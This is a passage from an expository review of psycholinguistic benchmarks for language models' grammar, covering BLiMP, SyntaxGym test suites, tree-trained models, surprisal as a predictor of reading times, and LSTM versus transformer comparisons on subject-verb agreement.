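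Scores vary a lot within categories. The LSTM's 51.7% on polarity items, close to the 50% expected from guessing, is the average of seven paradigms on which its scores ran from 2% to 100%. It got 2% on pairs like "Should Monica ever grin?" and "Monica should ever grin." On the same paradigm, Transformer-XL and the 5-gram model each got 1%, GPT-2 got 67% and people got 98%. The very low scores are probably because statements are much more common than questions in encyclopedia and news text, which makes the opening of the ungrammatical statement more probable. Marvin and Linzen's pairs beginning "No students" and "Most students" had a similar problem.

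GPT-2 scored only 49% on pairs that test whether a verb can take an object, such as "toured that art gallery" against "coped that art gallery", while the 5-gram model scored 91%. Warstadt and colleagues note that speakers can use a verb in a new way, and that "boast", which normally takes no object, takes one in "The spa boasts 10 pools". That might explain some of the trouble with argument structure, but people still got 87% of these pairs right.

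Distracting nouns lowered scores on BLiMP too. Warstadt and colleagues compared plain sentences ("The sisters bake") with ones that have another noun between subject and verb ("The sisters who met Cheryl bake", "The sisters of Cheryl bake"). GPT-2 lost 22 points, the LSTM 20 and Transformer-XL only 5. When an adjective came between determiner and noun, as in "that nice man", the neural models lost only 3 to 5 points, but the 5-gram model lost 35.

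Graichen and colleagues pooled BLiMP scores from 25 papers, 11 of which report scores by category. The average score was 72%, and only 8 of 368 category scores were no better than guessing. Median scores were high for agreement but below 75% for binding, argument structure, control and raising, quantifiers, polarity items and islands, most of which depend partly on meaning. The best model matched or beat the human score in 7 of the 11 categories they compared. Their data end in July 2025, and the literature they reviewed focuses heavily on BERT and its relatives, which tended to score higher than models that process text from left to right.

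### How much the scoring method matters

Most of the six newer models' scores are no higher than GPT-2's, although they were trained on far more text, and on argument structure and polarity items all six score lower. The scoring method may partly explain this. Warstadt and colleagues compared the total probability of the two sentences, while Wang and colleagues divided the log probability by the number of tokens. The two sentences of a BLiMP pair can have different numbers of tokens even though they have the same number of vocabulary entries.

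Suppose the grammatical sentence has 6 tokens and a total surprisal of 30 bits, and the ungrammatical one has 7 tokens, because its wrong word splits into two pieces, and a total of 33 bits. The model is right if we compare totals, because the grammatical sentence has the lower one, but wrong if we compare averages per token, which are 5.0 bits for the grammatical sentence and 4.7 for the ungrammatical one. The second piece of a split word is often easy to predict from the first, which lowers the average. It is unclear how often this happens in BLiMP, so it is best to compare the newer scores with one another.

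Warstadt and colleagues compared scoring whole sentences with scoring only the critical word. The two methods gave similar averages but some large differences on individual phenomena. Transformer-XL did much worse with whole sentences on binding and on both determiner-noun and subject-verb agreement, because the words after the critical one often reversed a correct preference. GPT-2 did better with whole sentences on binding. Warstadt and colleagues concluded that whole-sentence scoring, which works for all 67 paradigms, is good enough for a large and varied benchmark. The comparison supports that for the overall score, but for a claim about one model and one construction, it would be safer to try both methods.

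### Learning curves and a forecast

Warstadt and colleagues also tested how the amount of training text affects scores. They retrained the LSTM and Transformer-XL on samples of Wikipedia from 125,000 to 64 million tokens, with five random samples of each size. For each phenomenon, they fitted a straight line to the scores against the logarithm of the amount of text, so the slope is the gain in score from each doubling of the text.

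For the LSTM, doubling the training data added about 6.2 points on anaphor agreement, 4.3 on determiner-noun agreement, 0.8 on polarity items and 0.4 on islands. Transformer-XL's gains were similar. Perplexity fell steadily over the same range, from 595 with the smallest sample to 53 with the largest, so it could not be used to tell that some parts of grammar were barely improving.

They then extended the lines. If progress continued at this rate, both models would need well over $10^{20}$ tokens to match people on the hardest phenomena. The arithmetic for the LSTM on polarity items goes roughly like this. It scored 51.7% after 83 million tokens and people scored 88.1%, a gap of 36.4 points. At 0.78 points per doubling, that takes about 47 doublings:

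$$83{,}000{,}000 \times 2^{47} \approx 10^{22} \text{ tokens}$$

For islands the gap is 38 points and the slope is half as steep, so the forecast is over 100 doublings of the training data. When the slope is this close to zero, a small change in it changes the forecast by many orders of magnitude. Warstadt and colleagues also suspected that the true curve was S-shaped and only looked straight at this scale.

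Nobody has trained a model on anything like $10^{20}$ tokens, so the forecast hasn't been tested directly. But its slopes predicted other models' scores poorly, as results in the same paper already showed. GPT-2 was trained on an estimated 8 billion tokens, about six doublings more than Transformer-XL. At Transformer-XL's rate of improvement, that should have added 2 or 3 points on islands, but GPT-2 scored 22 points higher. GPT-2 was also a different model trained on more varied text, so the amount of data doesn't account for all of the gain. Model size alone seems to have mattered little, since four versions of GPT-2, from 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters, had nearly the same overall score.

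The pessimism about islands and polarity items has held up better. The six models that Wang and colleagues tested were trained on between 2 and 15 trillion tokens, at least 250 times as many as GPT-2, and none reached the human score on either phenomenon. Part of the shortfall may come from using probability as the measure. Wang and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on the models' internal states for ordinary sentences and scrambled copies of them. It picked the right sentence in 80% to 91% of the polarity pairs and 70% to 80% of the island pairs. So the models have information about polarity items that their sentence probabilities don't reflect, but on islands they fall short of people by either measure.

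### Rules that pass without any grammar

In *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition*, Vázquez Martínez, Heuser and colleagues (2023) made the most detailed case against BLiMP. Some researchers had proposed that a model is a good stand-in for a human learner if it does well on such a benchmark after training on no more text than a child hears. That follows only if a model can't do well without human-like grammar. Vázquez Martínez and colleagues tested this with two kinds of simple baseline.

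Two 5-gram models were trained on speech to children. One counted sequences of words and the other sequences of word classes, such as noun and verb. BabyBERTa, a small transformer trained on the same text, scored 60.7% on BLiMP, compared with 50.7% for the word model and 37.9% for the word-class model. Still, at least one of the two 5-gram models beat BabyBERTa on 23 of the 67 paradigms.

They also report a combined score of 68.3%, counting a pair as right if either counting model gets it right. They acknowledge that this is not a fair comparison, and it proves very little, because two people tossing coins would get 75% on average by the same count. The 23 paradigms are better evidence, but they show more about BabyBERTa's weakness than about BLiMP.

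For each paradigm, Vázquez Martínez and colleagues wrote a rule by hand that uses only surface features of the sentence, such as its words, their order and their last letters. The rules averaged 84.35% accuracy, more than GPT-2, and got every pair right in over a dozen paradigms.

| Example pair (grammatical option first) | Rule for choosing | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Many skateboards also / ever roll | The sentence without "ever" | 100% |
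| Should Monica / Monica should ever grin | The sentence that starts with a word like "should" | 97% |
| Andrew discussed five sick sons / five sick (after "four sons" or "four happy sons") | The sentence whose last word has occurred before | 99% |
| The sisters of Cheryl bake / bakes | The longer sentence | about 50% |
| The sisters who met Cheryl bake / bakes | The sentence with an odd number of words ending in "s" | about 55% |

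The rules work because the 1,000 pairs in each paradigm have nearly the same structure. In four of the six subject-verb paradigms, the verb comes right after its subject, so a model could pass using only counts of word pairs. In the other two, the subject is always the first noun, so a model could pass by matching the verb to that noun without working out the structure. The anaphor agreement pairs contain no distracting noun.

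But it's hard to see how a language model could pass in the same way. The people who wrote the rules knew the right answers and wrote a separate rule for each kind of pair. A language model gets no labels and isn't told which paradigm a pair comes from. Avoiding "ever" helps with the skateboard pair but not the Monica pair, where both sentences contain the word. Vázquez Martínez and colleagues don't claim that models use such rules, only that BLiMP can't rule it out.

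Two later findings make it less likely that models pass BLiMP using a collection of unrelated tricks. Graichen and colleagues found that models that do well on one BLiMP phenomenon tend to do well on the others, as they would if they had a general ability. Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, examined 25 open models that had all scored above chance on BLiMP. They averaged each model's internal states for grammatical sentences and for ungrammatical ones, and used the difference between the two averages to classify new sentences. The difference carried over across a broad range of phenomena, and plausibility and similar properties could not fully explain it. Separate tricks for each paradigm would probably not produce a difference that so many phenomena share.

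Vázquez Martínez and colleagues recommend a different collection, LI-Adger, which they turned into 2,391 minimal pairs. Its material comes from a linguistics journal and a syntax textbook. It has 519 sentence types, each with eight hand-written, plausible examples, and people rated every sentence on a scale. All the neural models they tested were further behind people on LI-Adger than on BLiMP. The models' scores also depended more on the choice of words. Across the eight sentences of a type, human ratings varied by 0.29 standard deviations on average, and the neural models' scores by 0.45 to 0.55. LI-Adger has an advantage over BLiMP here, since it shows how far a model's preference depends on vocabulary when the structure stays the same. But after a correction for word frequency and sentence length, a model that counts three-word sequences did about as well as BabyBERTa on LI-Adger, so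 a simple baseline can match a neural model even on a carefully written test.

### Odd sentences, narrow phenomena and doubtful labels

Templates also produce strange sentences, like the one about Sam and the glaciers. Vázquez Martínez and colleagues doubt that the strangeness always cancels out within a pair, because it might interact with the error, and Sprouse and colleagues had found that it can affect which of two sentences people choose.

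The formal argument of Hu and colleagues mostly supports BLiMP, because an unlikely message does no harm as long as both sentences in a pair express it. Many BLiMP pairs meet this condition. "Rose wasn't disturbing Mark" and "Rose wasn't boasting Mark" don't, and pairs that swap one verb for another are common under argument structure, where the newer models do poorly. The practical alternative is to write sentences by hand or take them from real text. *TatBLiMP* (2026), a benchmark for Tatar, describes such sentences as better but far fewer in number.

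BLiMP's phenomena are often narrower than their names suggest, as Warstadt and colleagues acknowledge. *BLiMPPI* (2026), a newer benchmark for polarity items, points out that all 7,000 of BLiMP's polarity pairs use the single word "ever", so they don't test "any" or "yet". *Under the Influence* (2026), a study of which training texts affect a model's grammar, used BLiMP for three other phenomena but took its polarity pairs from *BLiMPPI* because of problems with BLiMP's. The ellipsis pairs cover only one kind of missing noun, because most ellipsis makes a sentence shorter and BLiMP needs sentences of equal length. Graichen and colleagues suspect that these cases are unusually easy, which would explain why several models match or beat people on them. The binding pairs test only words like "himself", not the rules for "him" or for names. Warstadt and colleagues also warn against treating a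 good score as proof that a model has learned a rule. They give the filler-gap pairs as an example, because models pass some of them and fail others that seem to depend on the same knowledge.

Graichen and colleagues also object that the overall score gives every paradigm the same weight, whatever its difficulty or importance. The three kinds of agreement make up 16 of the 67 paradigms, or 24% of the score, and ellipsis makes up 3%. This weighting has little effect on GPT-2's total, which would rise from 81.5% to 82.8% if each of the 12 phenomena counted equally.

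Some of the pairs are faulty. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* removed six whose two sentences are identical. Results on single paradigms can also be unstable. In that study, scores on pairs with sentences like "It's herself who Karen criticized" had a standard deviation of 8.7 points across five reference models.

Checking all 67,000 pairs with people would be expensive, so Tang and Qu tested whether language models could do it instead. They used three models, one each from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. When asked to choose the better sentence, the models agreed with the human majority on 93.7% to 95.3% of the BLiMP pairs, more often than a panel of five people did. But when the human judges had not supported the benchmark's label, the models usually agreed with the label anyway. They caught only 9% to 20% of these pairs, while a single person caught 47%.

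They also made mistakes in the other direction, which favoured language models. In the main version of the test, Google's model rated each sentence separately, and Tang and Qu counted a pair as suspect when the sentence meant to be grammatical did not get the higher rating. Among pairs that people had accepted, ten open models scored 15.7 points lower on the suspect ones than on the rest. That figure comes from only 23 suspect pairs and has a wide margin of error, but larger sets in Quebec French and Dutch showed the same pattern. Deleting suspect pairs without asking people would therefore remove many of the pairs that models get wrong and people get right.

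## SyntaxGym and tests built like psycholinguistic experiments

A model may prefer the wrong sentence of a minimal pair for reasons that have little to do with the rule under test. Marvin and Linzen's LSTM did badly on "No students have ever lived here" mainly because few sentences begin with "No students". Psychologists who study reading have a similar problem, since a person may read a word slowly for many reasons. So they write each sentence in several versions that differ in one feature at a time, and measure reading times at one particular word.

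Hu, Gauthier and colleagues applied this method to language models. They put together 34 sets of sentences, 33 of them adapted from earlier studies, and trained several kinds of model on different amounts of text to see which did well. *SyntaxGym* (Gauthier, Hu and colleagues, 2020) describes a website the same group built for running such tests.

### How a test suite works

A test suite usually has 20 to 30 items. An item is a group of sentences that share most of their words and come in several versions, called conditions. The designer chooses a critical region and writes a prediction about which conditions should have the higher surprisal there. This item comes from an agreement suite:

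| Subject | Beginning of the sentence | Grammatical verb | Ungrammatical verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular | The farmer near the clerks | knows | know |
| Plural | The farmers near the clerk | know | knows |

To pass the item, the model must assign "knows" a higher probability than "know" in the first row and a lower one in the second. Its score on the suite is the percentage of items it passes.

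A model that always prefers singular verbs would score 50% if each row were a separate minimal pair. Here it scores 0%, because it fails the second half of every item. A model that guessed would pass both halves a quarter of the time. Most suites require several inequalities to hold at once, and guessing would score about 25% over the whole collection, compared with 50% on BLiMP.

Few researchers can both design a careful experiment on grammar and run a large neural network, so the website divided the work. A linguist could enter a new suite through a form in the browser, and an engineer could submit a model in a standard software package that returned the surprisal of each token. The website ran every model on every suite and showed the average surprisal for each region of the sentence, so users could see where a preference arose. The site started with eight models and 33 suites.

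Linguists wrote these sentences by hand, whereas a program generated BLiMP's from templates. Gauthier and colleagues argue that the two collections complement each other. Templates produce many more sentences, which averages out noise, but some phenomena, such as garden-path sentences, depend too much on word choice and world knowledge for templates to capture.

### A garden-path item, step by step

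A garden-path sentence leads the reader to a wrong analysis and then contradicts it. The standard example in this suite is "The child kicked in the chaos found her way back home". Most readers take "kicked" as the main verb and think the child did the kicking. When they reach "found", they have to work out that somebody kicked the child.

This misreading needs two things. The writer has to leave out "who was", and the verb has to be ambiguous. "Kicked" can be a past tense ("the child kicked") or a participle ("the child was kicked"). "Forgotten" can only be a participle, so "The child forgotten in the chaos" doesn't mislead anyone. The suite varies both features, which gives four conditions:

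| Condition | Sentence up to the critical word | "Who was" | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The child kicked in the chaos **found** | Left out | Ambiguous |
| B | The child who was kicked in the chaos **found** | Present | Ambiguous |
| C | The child forgotten in the chaos **found** | Left out | Unambiguous |
| D | The child who was forgotten in the chaos **found** | Present | Unambiguous |

All four sentences are grammatical. The suite tests whether the model, like a reader, has settled on an analysis of the sentence before it reaches "found". If $S_A$ is the surprisal of "found" in condition A, and so on, the model has to satisfy three inequalities:

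$$S_A > S_B \qquad S_A > S_C \qquad S_A - S_B > S_C - S_D$$

According to the first, adding "who was" makes "found" less surprising after "kicked". According to the second, replacing "kicked" with "forgotten" also makes it less surprising. The third requires "who was" to help more after "kicked" than after "forgotten", where there was no ambiguity to remove. Here are invented surprisals, in bits, for two items:

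| Item | A | B | C | D | A − B | C − D | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.0 | 9.0 | 10.0 | 8.5 | 5.0 | 1.5 | Passes |
| 2 | 13.0 | 10.0 | 11.0 | 7.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 | Fails |

The first item meets all three conditions. The second meets the first two, since 13 is more than 10 and more than 11, but it fails the third, because leaving out "who was" raises the surprisal of "found" by 3 bits after "kicked" and by 4 bits after the unambiguous "forgotten". The model may assign higher surprisal to all shortened clauses of this kind because they are less common, in which case the extra surprisal in the "kicked" sentence has nothing to do with the verb's ambiguity. A test that compared only A and B would have counted both items as correct.

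### What the extra conditions rule out

Like other tests that compare the same word after different beginnings, this one is unaffected by how common the word is or by what follows it.

The design also keeps models that only count short sequences of words from scoring well. A 5-gram model predicts "found" from the four words before it. In both A and B these are "kicked in the chaos", so the model gives "found" the same surprisal in both and fails the first inequality every time. Hu, Gauthier and colleagues designed most of the suites so that a 5-gram model could not do better than chance, and in their experiment it never scored much above chance.

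The polarity suites handle the problem with "No students" in a similar way. Each item has two places where "no" can occur, and only the first permits "any" later on:

| Condition | Sentence | Grammatical? |
|---|---|---|
| A | No managers that respected the guard have had any luck | Yes |
| B | The managers that respected no guard have had any luck | No |
| C | The managers that respected the guard have had any luck | No |
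| D | No managers that respected no guard have had any luck | Yes |

The test compares the probability of "any" itself in the different sentences, so the low probability of a sentence that begins with "No managers" has no direct effect. "Any" has to be more probable in A than in C, in D than in B, and in A than in B. The last comparison catches a model that has learned only that "any" tends to follow "no" somewhere in the sentence. Of the 24 possible orders of the four probabilities, five satisfy all three inequalities, so guessing would pass about 21% of items. (The paper gives 5/32, or about 16%.)

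Because they are built so carefully, SyntaxGym suites contain few items. In an example run from Gauthier and colleagues, GPT-2 passes 22 of the 28 items in a garden-path suite, or 79%. With so few items, the standard error is nearly 8 points, and a different set of 28 items might easily have given 70% or 85%. A BLiMP paradigm has 1,000 pairs, although they all come from one template.

### The six groups

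Hu, Gauthier and colleagues sorted the suites into six groups, which they call circuits, according to what a program must keep track of to pass them.

| Group | Suites | What the model has to do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 3 | Match the verb to its subject across a distracting noun | The farmer near the clerks knows / know many people |
| Licensing | 10 | Accept "any", "ever" or "herself" only where an earlier word permits it | The author next to the senators hurt herself |
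| Garden-path effects | 6 | React to a word that contradicts the likely analysis | As the ship crossed the waters remained blue and calm |
| Gross syntactic expectation | 4 | Expect a second clause after an opening such as "after" | After the minister praised the building, it started to rain |
| Centre embedding | 2 | Produce the verbs of nested clauses in the right order | The painting that the artist painted deteriorated / deteriorated painted |
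| Long-distance dependencies | 8 | Link a phrase to a distant position in the sentence | What the worker did was board the plane |

The suites in this list add up to 33, one fewer than the paper's total. The collection covers 16 of the 47 phenomena in a standard introductory syntax textbook.

Some prediction rules also reflect a decision about what is really ungrammatical. "What the worker did was the plane" is odd, but it makes sense if the worker's job was to repair the plane. The rule for that suite therefore adds the surprisals of the two bad versions and compares the total with the total for the two good ones. A model can pass even if it assigns this sentence fairly low surprisal, as long as it assigns high enough surprisal to "What the worker repaired was board the plane".

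### Perplexity and the syntactic score

For their main experiment, Hu, Gauthier and colleagues trained five kinds of model on newspaper text from the late 1980s. They used four samples, of about 1, 5, 14 and 42 million words, and each larger sample contained the smaller ones.

Two of the models were a standard LSTM and a 5-gram model. The third, the ordered-neurons LSTM (ON-LSTM), has a memory arranged to favour nested structure but learns from plain text. The fourth was a GPT-2 transformer trained from scratch. The fifth, the recurrent neural network grammar (RNNG), learns to predict the words of a sentence together with its parse tree, a diagram of how words group into phrases and phrases into larger phrases. Training it requires a tree for every sentence, which the researchers produced with an existing parsing program.

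The RNNG gives a probability to each combination of a sentence $x$ and a tree $y$, so the probability of the sentence alone is a sum over all its possible trees:

$$P(x) = \sum_y P(x, y)$$

There are far too many trees to sum over, so the program keeps only the most probable partial trees as it moves through the sentence. Summing over those gives an approximate surprisal for each word.

These are the perplexities of the models on the same test text:

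| Model | 1 million words | 5 million | 14 million | 42 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 98 | 66 | 59 | 57 |
| ON-LSTM | 72 | 54 | 56 | 56 |
| RNNG | 122 | 87 | 71 | 70 |
| GPT-2 | 530 | 183 | 37 | 32 |
| 5-gram | 240 | 159 | 126 | 106 |

The columns are not strictly comparable, because models trained on more text also have a larger vocabulary to choose from. Within each column, the RNNG predicted text worse than the LSTM. But *On the Predictive Power of Neural Language Models* (Wilcox, Gauthier and colleagues, 2020) reports from the same tests that even the lowest-scoring RNNG did better on the suites than the best LSTM. This suggests that perplexity is not a reliable measure of grammatical knowledge. Among models trained on the full 42 million words, syntactic scores varied a lot in ways that perplexity did not explain.

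The researchers also tested five models pretrained on much more text, including Google's large LSTM and the one that Gulordava and colleagues had tuned. GPT-2 XL scored highest overall, with more than twice the standard LSTM's score. The RNNG did about as well as the Gulordava LSTM in every group, even though the Gulordava LSTM was trained on 90 million words of Wikipedia.

### Architecture and amount of text

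Scores differed more between kinds of model than between amounts of training text. Hu, Gauthier and colleagues fitted a regression that predicted the scores from both factors, then left out one factor at a time. Leaving out the kind of model worsened the fit more than leaving out the amount of text, but the two reduced regressions differed by only 7 points on AIC, a standard measure of fit. Both factors had a statistically significant effect.

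The GPT-2 models trained on 14 and 42 million words scored about as high as the original GPT-2, which was trained on roughly 200 times as much text as the 42-million-word model.

This result has a serious problem. GPT-2 works with word pieces, and the researchers used the original GPT-2's list of pieces, which already carried useful information from a far larger collection of text. When Hu, Gauthier and colleagues trained GPT-2 on whole words instead, its perplexity was still good but its syntactic scores dropped sharply. Much of the small GPT-2 models' success probably came from the pieces, so the experiment is weak evidence on whether transformers as such learn grammar from less text. Wilcox, Gauthier and colleagues suggest that pieces give a model better probabilities for rare words. GPT-2 also did very badly on the smallest samples, perhaps because there was too little text to set its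 124 million parameters.

The comparison between the RNNG and the LSTM doesn't have this problem, since both worked with the same whole words. However, the parser that supplied the RNNG's trees had learned from sentences annotated by humans, so the RNNG saw few words but received expert information about each sentence. The result shows that telling a model about phrase structure is an efficient way to teach it syntax, but not that a model could work out the same structure from a small amount of plain text.

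Results also varied between groups of suites and were weakest on licensing. Most of the models trained for the experiment did poorly on it, as did the two large LSTMs, while the original GPT-2 and GPT-2 XL did better. The kind of model made little difference. Hu, Gauthier and colleagues suggest that licensing is hard to learn because the second word is optional. Every present-tense verb has to agree with its subject, so a model gets constant feedback on agreement, but a sentence that begins with "No managers" may never contain "any" or "ever". The text therefore gives much weaker evidence about the connection.

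Five of the suites had a second version with extra words before the critical region, such as "the waters of the Atlantic Ocean" instead of "the waters". A model that tracks the structure should give the same answers on both versions. GPT-2 XL scored close to the maximum on both, and the RNNG was more stable than the ON-LSTM.

### Why BLiMP pointed to the data

The BLiMP results suggested that training data matter more than the kind of model, since the LSTM and Transformer-XL scored about the same and GPT-2, trained on far more text, did much better. Several differences between the studies could explain the disagreement.

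One difference between the two studies is the choice of models. Warstadt and colleagues compared two networks that both learned from plain text. In the other study, the clearest difference between architectures came from the RNNG, which learned from trees. BLiMP's comparison included no model trained on trees, so it could not have found that effect.

The two studies also differ in their mix of tests. Hu, Gauthier and colleagues found that the amount of text had little effect within most groups, except that the models with the least text did poorly on agreement. BLiMP's learning curves were also steepest for agreement. But agreement makes up a much larger share of BLiMP than of these suites, so more text raises the BLiMP average more.

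The range of training sizes also differed. A sample of 42 million words is small by the standards of 2020, and BLiMP's evidence that more training data helps rests largely on GPT-2, which had a much larger training set. GPT-2 also differed from the LSTM in other ways, so comparing the two can't separate the causes any better than the comparison involving word pieces.

### Models trained with trees since 2020

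Transformers made it easier to give a model syntax trees. Researchers can add the tree's brackets to the text as extra tokens, so that "Cats chase mice" becomes something like "(S Cats (VP chase mice VP) S)", where S marks the sentence and VP the verb phrase. An ordinary transformer can then learn to predict words and brackets together.

In *A Scaled-Up Empirical Study of Syntactic Language Models*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on models with up to 1 billion parameters, several times more than in most earlier attempts. They compared each tree model with a transformer of the same size that received only the words. The table shows the overall scores on BLiMP and the average scores over the six groups of suites from Hu, Gauthier and colleagues.

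| Parameters | Training text | Suites: words only | Suites: with trees | BLiMP: words only | BLiMP: with trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | BBC news, 10 billion tokens with many repeats | 69.8% | 81.4% | 70.8% | 81.0% |
| 500 million | BBC news, 0.8 billion tokens, repeats removed | 80.9% | 83.4% | 72.3% | 82.8% |
| 1 billion | Educational web pages, 100 billion tokens | 88.0% | 90.0% | 79.7% | 81.8% |

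On the suites, the advantage of trees fell from 11.6 points to about 2. The training text changed along with the model size, so size alone may not explain the drop. On BLiMP the advantage stayed at about 10 points when the models grew from 100 to 500 million parameters on news text, and shrank to 2 points only with the much larger web collection. That would fit the idea that a model can learn from a large amount of varied text most of what it would have learned from trees. Confirming this would take an experiment that changed only the model size or only the training text.

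Trees also make the text about 2.4 times as long, which gives the model more steps of computation per sentence. To test whether the extra steps explained the gains, the researchers trained models on text with a meaningless "pause" token after every word. At 100 million parameters, pauses alone raised the score on the suites from 69.8% to 75.1%, and two per word raised it to 77.0%, so the extra steps may account for part of the trees' advantage at that size, where it was largest. At the two larger sizes, pauses lowered the score slightly, while trees raised it.

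The study's abstract reports no clear advantage for trees at the largest scale, but this finding is about general tasks such as answering questions. On these tasks, the best tree model averaged 55.9%, a model with two pauses per word 55.8%, and the model that saw only words 53.2%.

At 1 billion parameters, the words-only model still scored lowest on licensing, at 74.8%. The tree model scored 78.2% on licensing and slightly lower, 77.5%, on long-distance dependencies. Both models scored at least 93% on garden paths, centre embedding and gross syntactic expectation. Small differences in group scores mean little. On agreement, the words-only model scored 87.7% and the tree model 86.0%, which is what 50 and 49 correct answers out of 57 would give.

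A model can also learn to build its own trees, without any supplied by a person or parser. In *Generative Pretrained Structured Transformers*, Hu, Ji and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer together with a second network that searched for the grouping of words that best helped it reconstruct the sentence. Trained on 116 million tokens of Wikipedia, this model scored 73.4% on the suites, compared with 66.6% for a GPT-2 of similar size. On 9 billion tokens of web text, the smaller version scored slightly below its GPT-2 counterpart (82.6% against 83.3%) and the larger version scored above it (87.2% against 83.0%). Here too, structure helped less consistently with more text. But the researchers warn that so few test items make the scores unstable, noting that their larger plain GPT-2 did slightly worse than the smaller one.

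### Does surprisal match human reading times?

Wilcox, Gauthier and colleagues used largely the same models to test how well surprisal predicts human reading times on ordinary text in three datasets. For most models, reading time rose roughly in proportion to surprisal, and models with lower perplexity predicted reading times better. Once the researchers controlled for perplexity, models that scored higher on the syntactic suites didn't predict reading times any better. That may be because ordinary text contains few sentences like those in the suites.

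If reading time is proportional to surprisal, then surprisal should predict the size of a garden-path effect as well as its direction. To test this, a researcher can estimate from other words how many milliseconds each extra bit of surprisal adds to reading time, then multiply that number by the difference in surprisal between the ambiguous sentence and its unambiguous version. At 12 milliseconds per bit, the 5-bit difference in the invented item above would predict that people take 60 milliseconds longer to read "found" after "kicked" than after "who was kicked".

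Wilcox, Vani and Levy (2021), in *A Targeted Assessment of Incremental Processing in Neural Language Models and Humans*, did this for 16 of the suites. People read each sentence by repeatedly choosing between two possible next words, and the time each choice took showed how difficult the word was. An item counted as consistent with a suite's predictions if people were slower where the model should be more surprised. By this measure people did about as well as the models, scoring above chance on 13 of the 16 suites. They did worst on sentences such as "The lawyer who the judges fear hurt herself", where a plural noun comes between "herself" and the singular noun it refers to.

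The models predicted slowdowns that were too small, by an average of 95 milliseconds for GPT-2, 107 for the RNNG and 126 for Google's LSTM. For the predictions to match people on most tests, each bit of surprisal would have had to add about 4 times as many milliseconds for GPT-2 and 11 times as many for the RNNG. The percentage of correct items does not reflect these errors in size.

Garden-path sentences show the largest mismatch. Marten van Schijndel and Tal Linzen found in 2021 that LSTM surprisal correctly predicted that these sentences slow people down, but greatly underestimated by how much. Their two sets of reading times came from only 73 and 224 people, too few to establish which kinds of garden path were hardest. *Large-scale benchmark yields no evidence that language model surprisal explains syntactic disambiguation* (Huang, Arehalli and colleagues, 2024) repeated the test with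 2,000 people, who pressed a button to reveal each word, and added a transformer. Surprisal from both models again greatly underestimated the difficulty. It also failed to predict which kinds of garden path were hardest, and explained only some of the differences between individual sentences.

Button-press times combine everything a reader does at a word into one number, so they can't show which part of reading surprisal fails to predict. Timkey, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Eye movements reveal a dissociation between prediction and structural processing difficulty*, recorded the eye movements of 368 people and compared them with 409 different estimates of surprisal. Surprisal largely predicted how much longer readers looked at the critical word when they then moved on to the next one, but not when they went back to reread earlier words. All 409 estimates failed in the same way, so a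 better language model is unlikely to fix this. Timkey and colleagues think that surprisal measures the routine part of reading, and that going back reflects the extra work of noticing a wrong analysis of the sentence and replacing it.

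## Where transformers scored below recurrent networks

Transformers replaced recurrent networks in nearly all large language models soon after 2017, but recurrent networks scored higher on grammar in several comparisons from the following years. These comparisons are hard to interpret because the models often differed in more than their architecture. One might have had more parameters or more training text, or the researchers might have tuned it more carefully or scored it differently.

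### LSTMs and transformers on the same agreement sentences

Tran, Bisazza and Monz (2018), in *The Importance of Being Recurrent for Modeling Hierarchical Structure*, ran one of the more even comparisons. They trained an LSTM and a transformer on the same tenth of the Wikipedia sentences that Linzen and colleagues had collected, with the same 10,000-word vocabulary. For each design they searched the same ranges of depth, width and learning rate and kept the best version, but they did not fix the number of parameters.

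The LSTM chose the right verb more often than the transformer, both after next-word training and after training to predict whether the coming verb was singular or plural. Its lead was small overall but grew with the distance between subject and verb and with the number of attractors. This is surprising, because only the transformer has direct access to the subject at any distance.

Tran and colleagues suggest that the LSTM's limited memory helps it. An LSTM must compress everything it has read into a single vector, so during training it has to learn which parts of a sentence matter later, and much of that depends on structure. A transformer keeps all the earlier words, so it does not have to. This is an interpretation, since no experiment in the study changed only the memory. It fits the results of a second test in the same study, in which the models had to work out the logical relation between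 two formulas built from six symbols and the words "and", "or" and "not". The two models did equally well after training on formulas of all lengths, but after training only on short ones the LSTM did better, including on longer formulas.

The LSTM also had a slightly lower perplexity (67.06 against 69.14), so it may simply have been the better-trained model.

### Recurrence without a memory limit

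Dehghani, Gouws and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Transformers*, changed the transformer instead. An ordinary transformer passes its representation of each word through a stack of different layers. Theirs applies the same layer repeatedly, so its recurrence is over successive revisions of the representations, while an LSTM's is over the words of the sentence. Their model can still attend to every earlier word. They trained it to predict the next word in the agreement sentences and compared it with an ordinary transformer and with another group's best published LSTM result. The table gives the percentage of verbs each model got right.

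| Attractors | LSTM | Transformer | Universal Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.3 | 97.3 | 99.3 |
| 1 | 97.2 | 94.1 | 97.1 |
| 2 | 95.0 | 93.2 | 96.9 |
| 3 | 92.2 | 91.7 | 94.0 |
| 4 | 90.0 | 90.1 | 92.1 |
| 5 | 84.2 | 88.3 | 89.2 |
| All sentences | 99.1 | 96.2 | 99.2 |

The Universal Transformer matched the LSTM overall and beat it on the harder sentences, so a model can do well on this task without compressing the sentence into one vector. The ordinary transformer's results also conflict with those of Tran and colleagues. It trailed the LSTM most on sentences with few attractors and was ahead on those with five. The transformer's lead there is weak evidence, because sentences with five attractors are rare and the LSTM figures come from a different study with its own training set-up. Still, the LSTM's lead clearly doesn't always grow with difficulty.

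Abnar, Dehghani and Zuidema (2020), in *Transferring Inductive Biases Through Knowledge Distillation*, reused the same sentences and dealt with the perplexity problem. They trained each design at two sizes, with roughly equal numbers of parameters across designs at each size, and did four runs of each model. To keep the many easy sentences from hiding results on the hard ones, they computed accuracy separately for each number of attractors and averaged those accuracies.

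| Model trained on next words | Perplexity | Accuracy, averaged over attractor groups |
|---|---|---|
| Larger transformer | 57.5 | 91.9% |
| Smaller transformer | 55.3 | 92.6% |
| Larger LSTM | 56.7 | 94.0% |
| Smaller LSTM | 58.1 | 93.7% |

The smaller transformer predicted text best of the four models but did worse on agreement than either LSTM. Better general training therefore does not fully explain the LSTMs' advantage, which was only one or two points.

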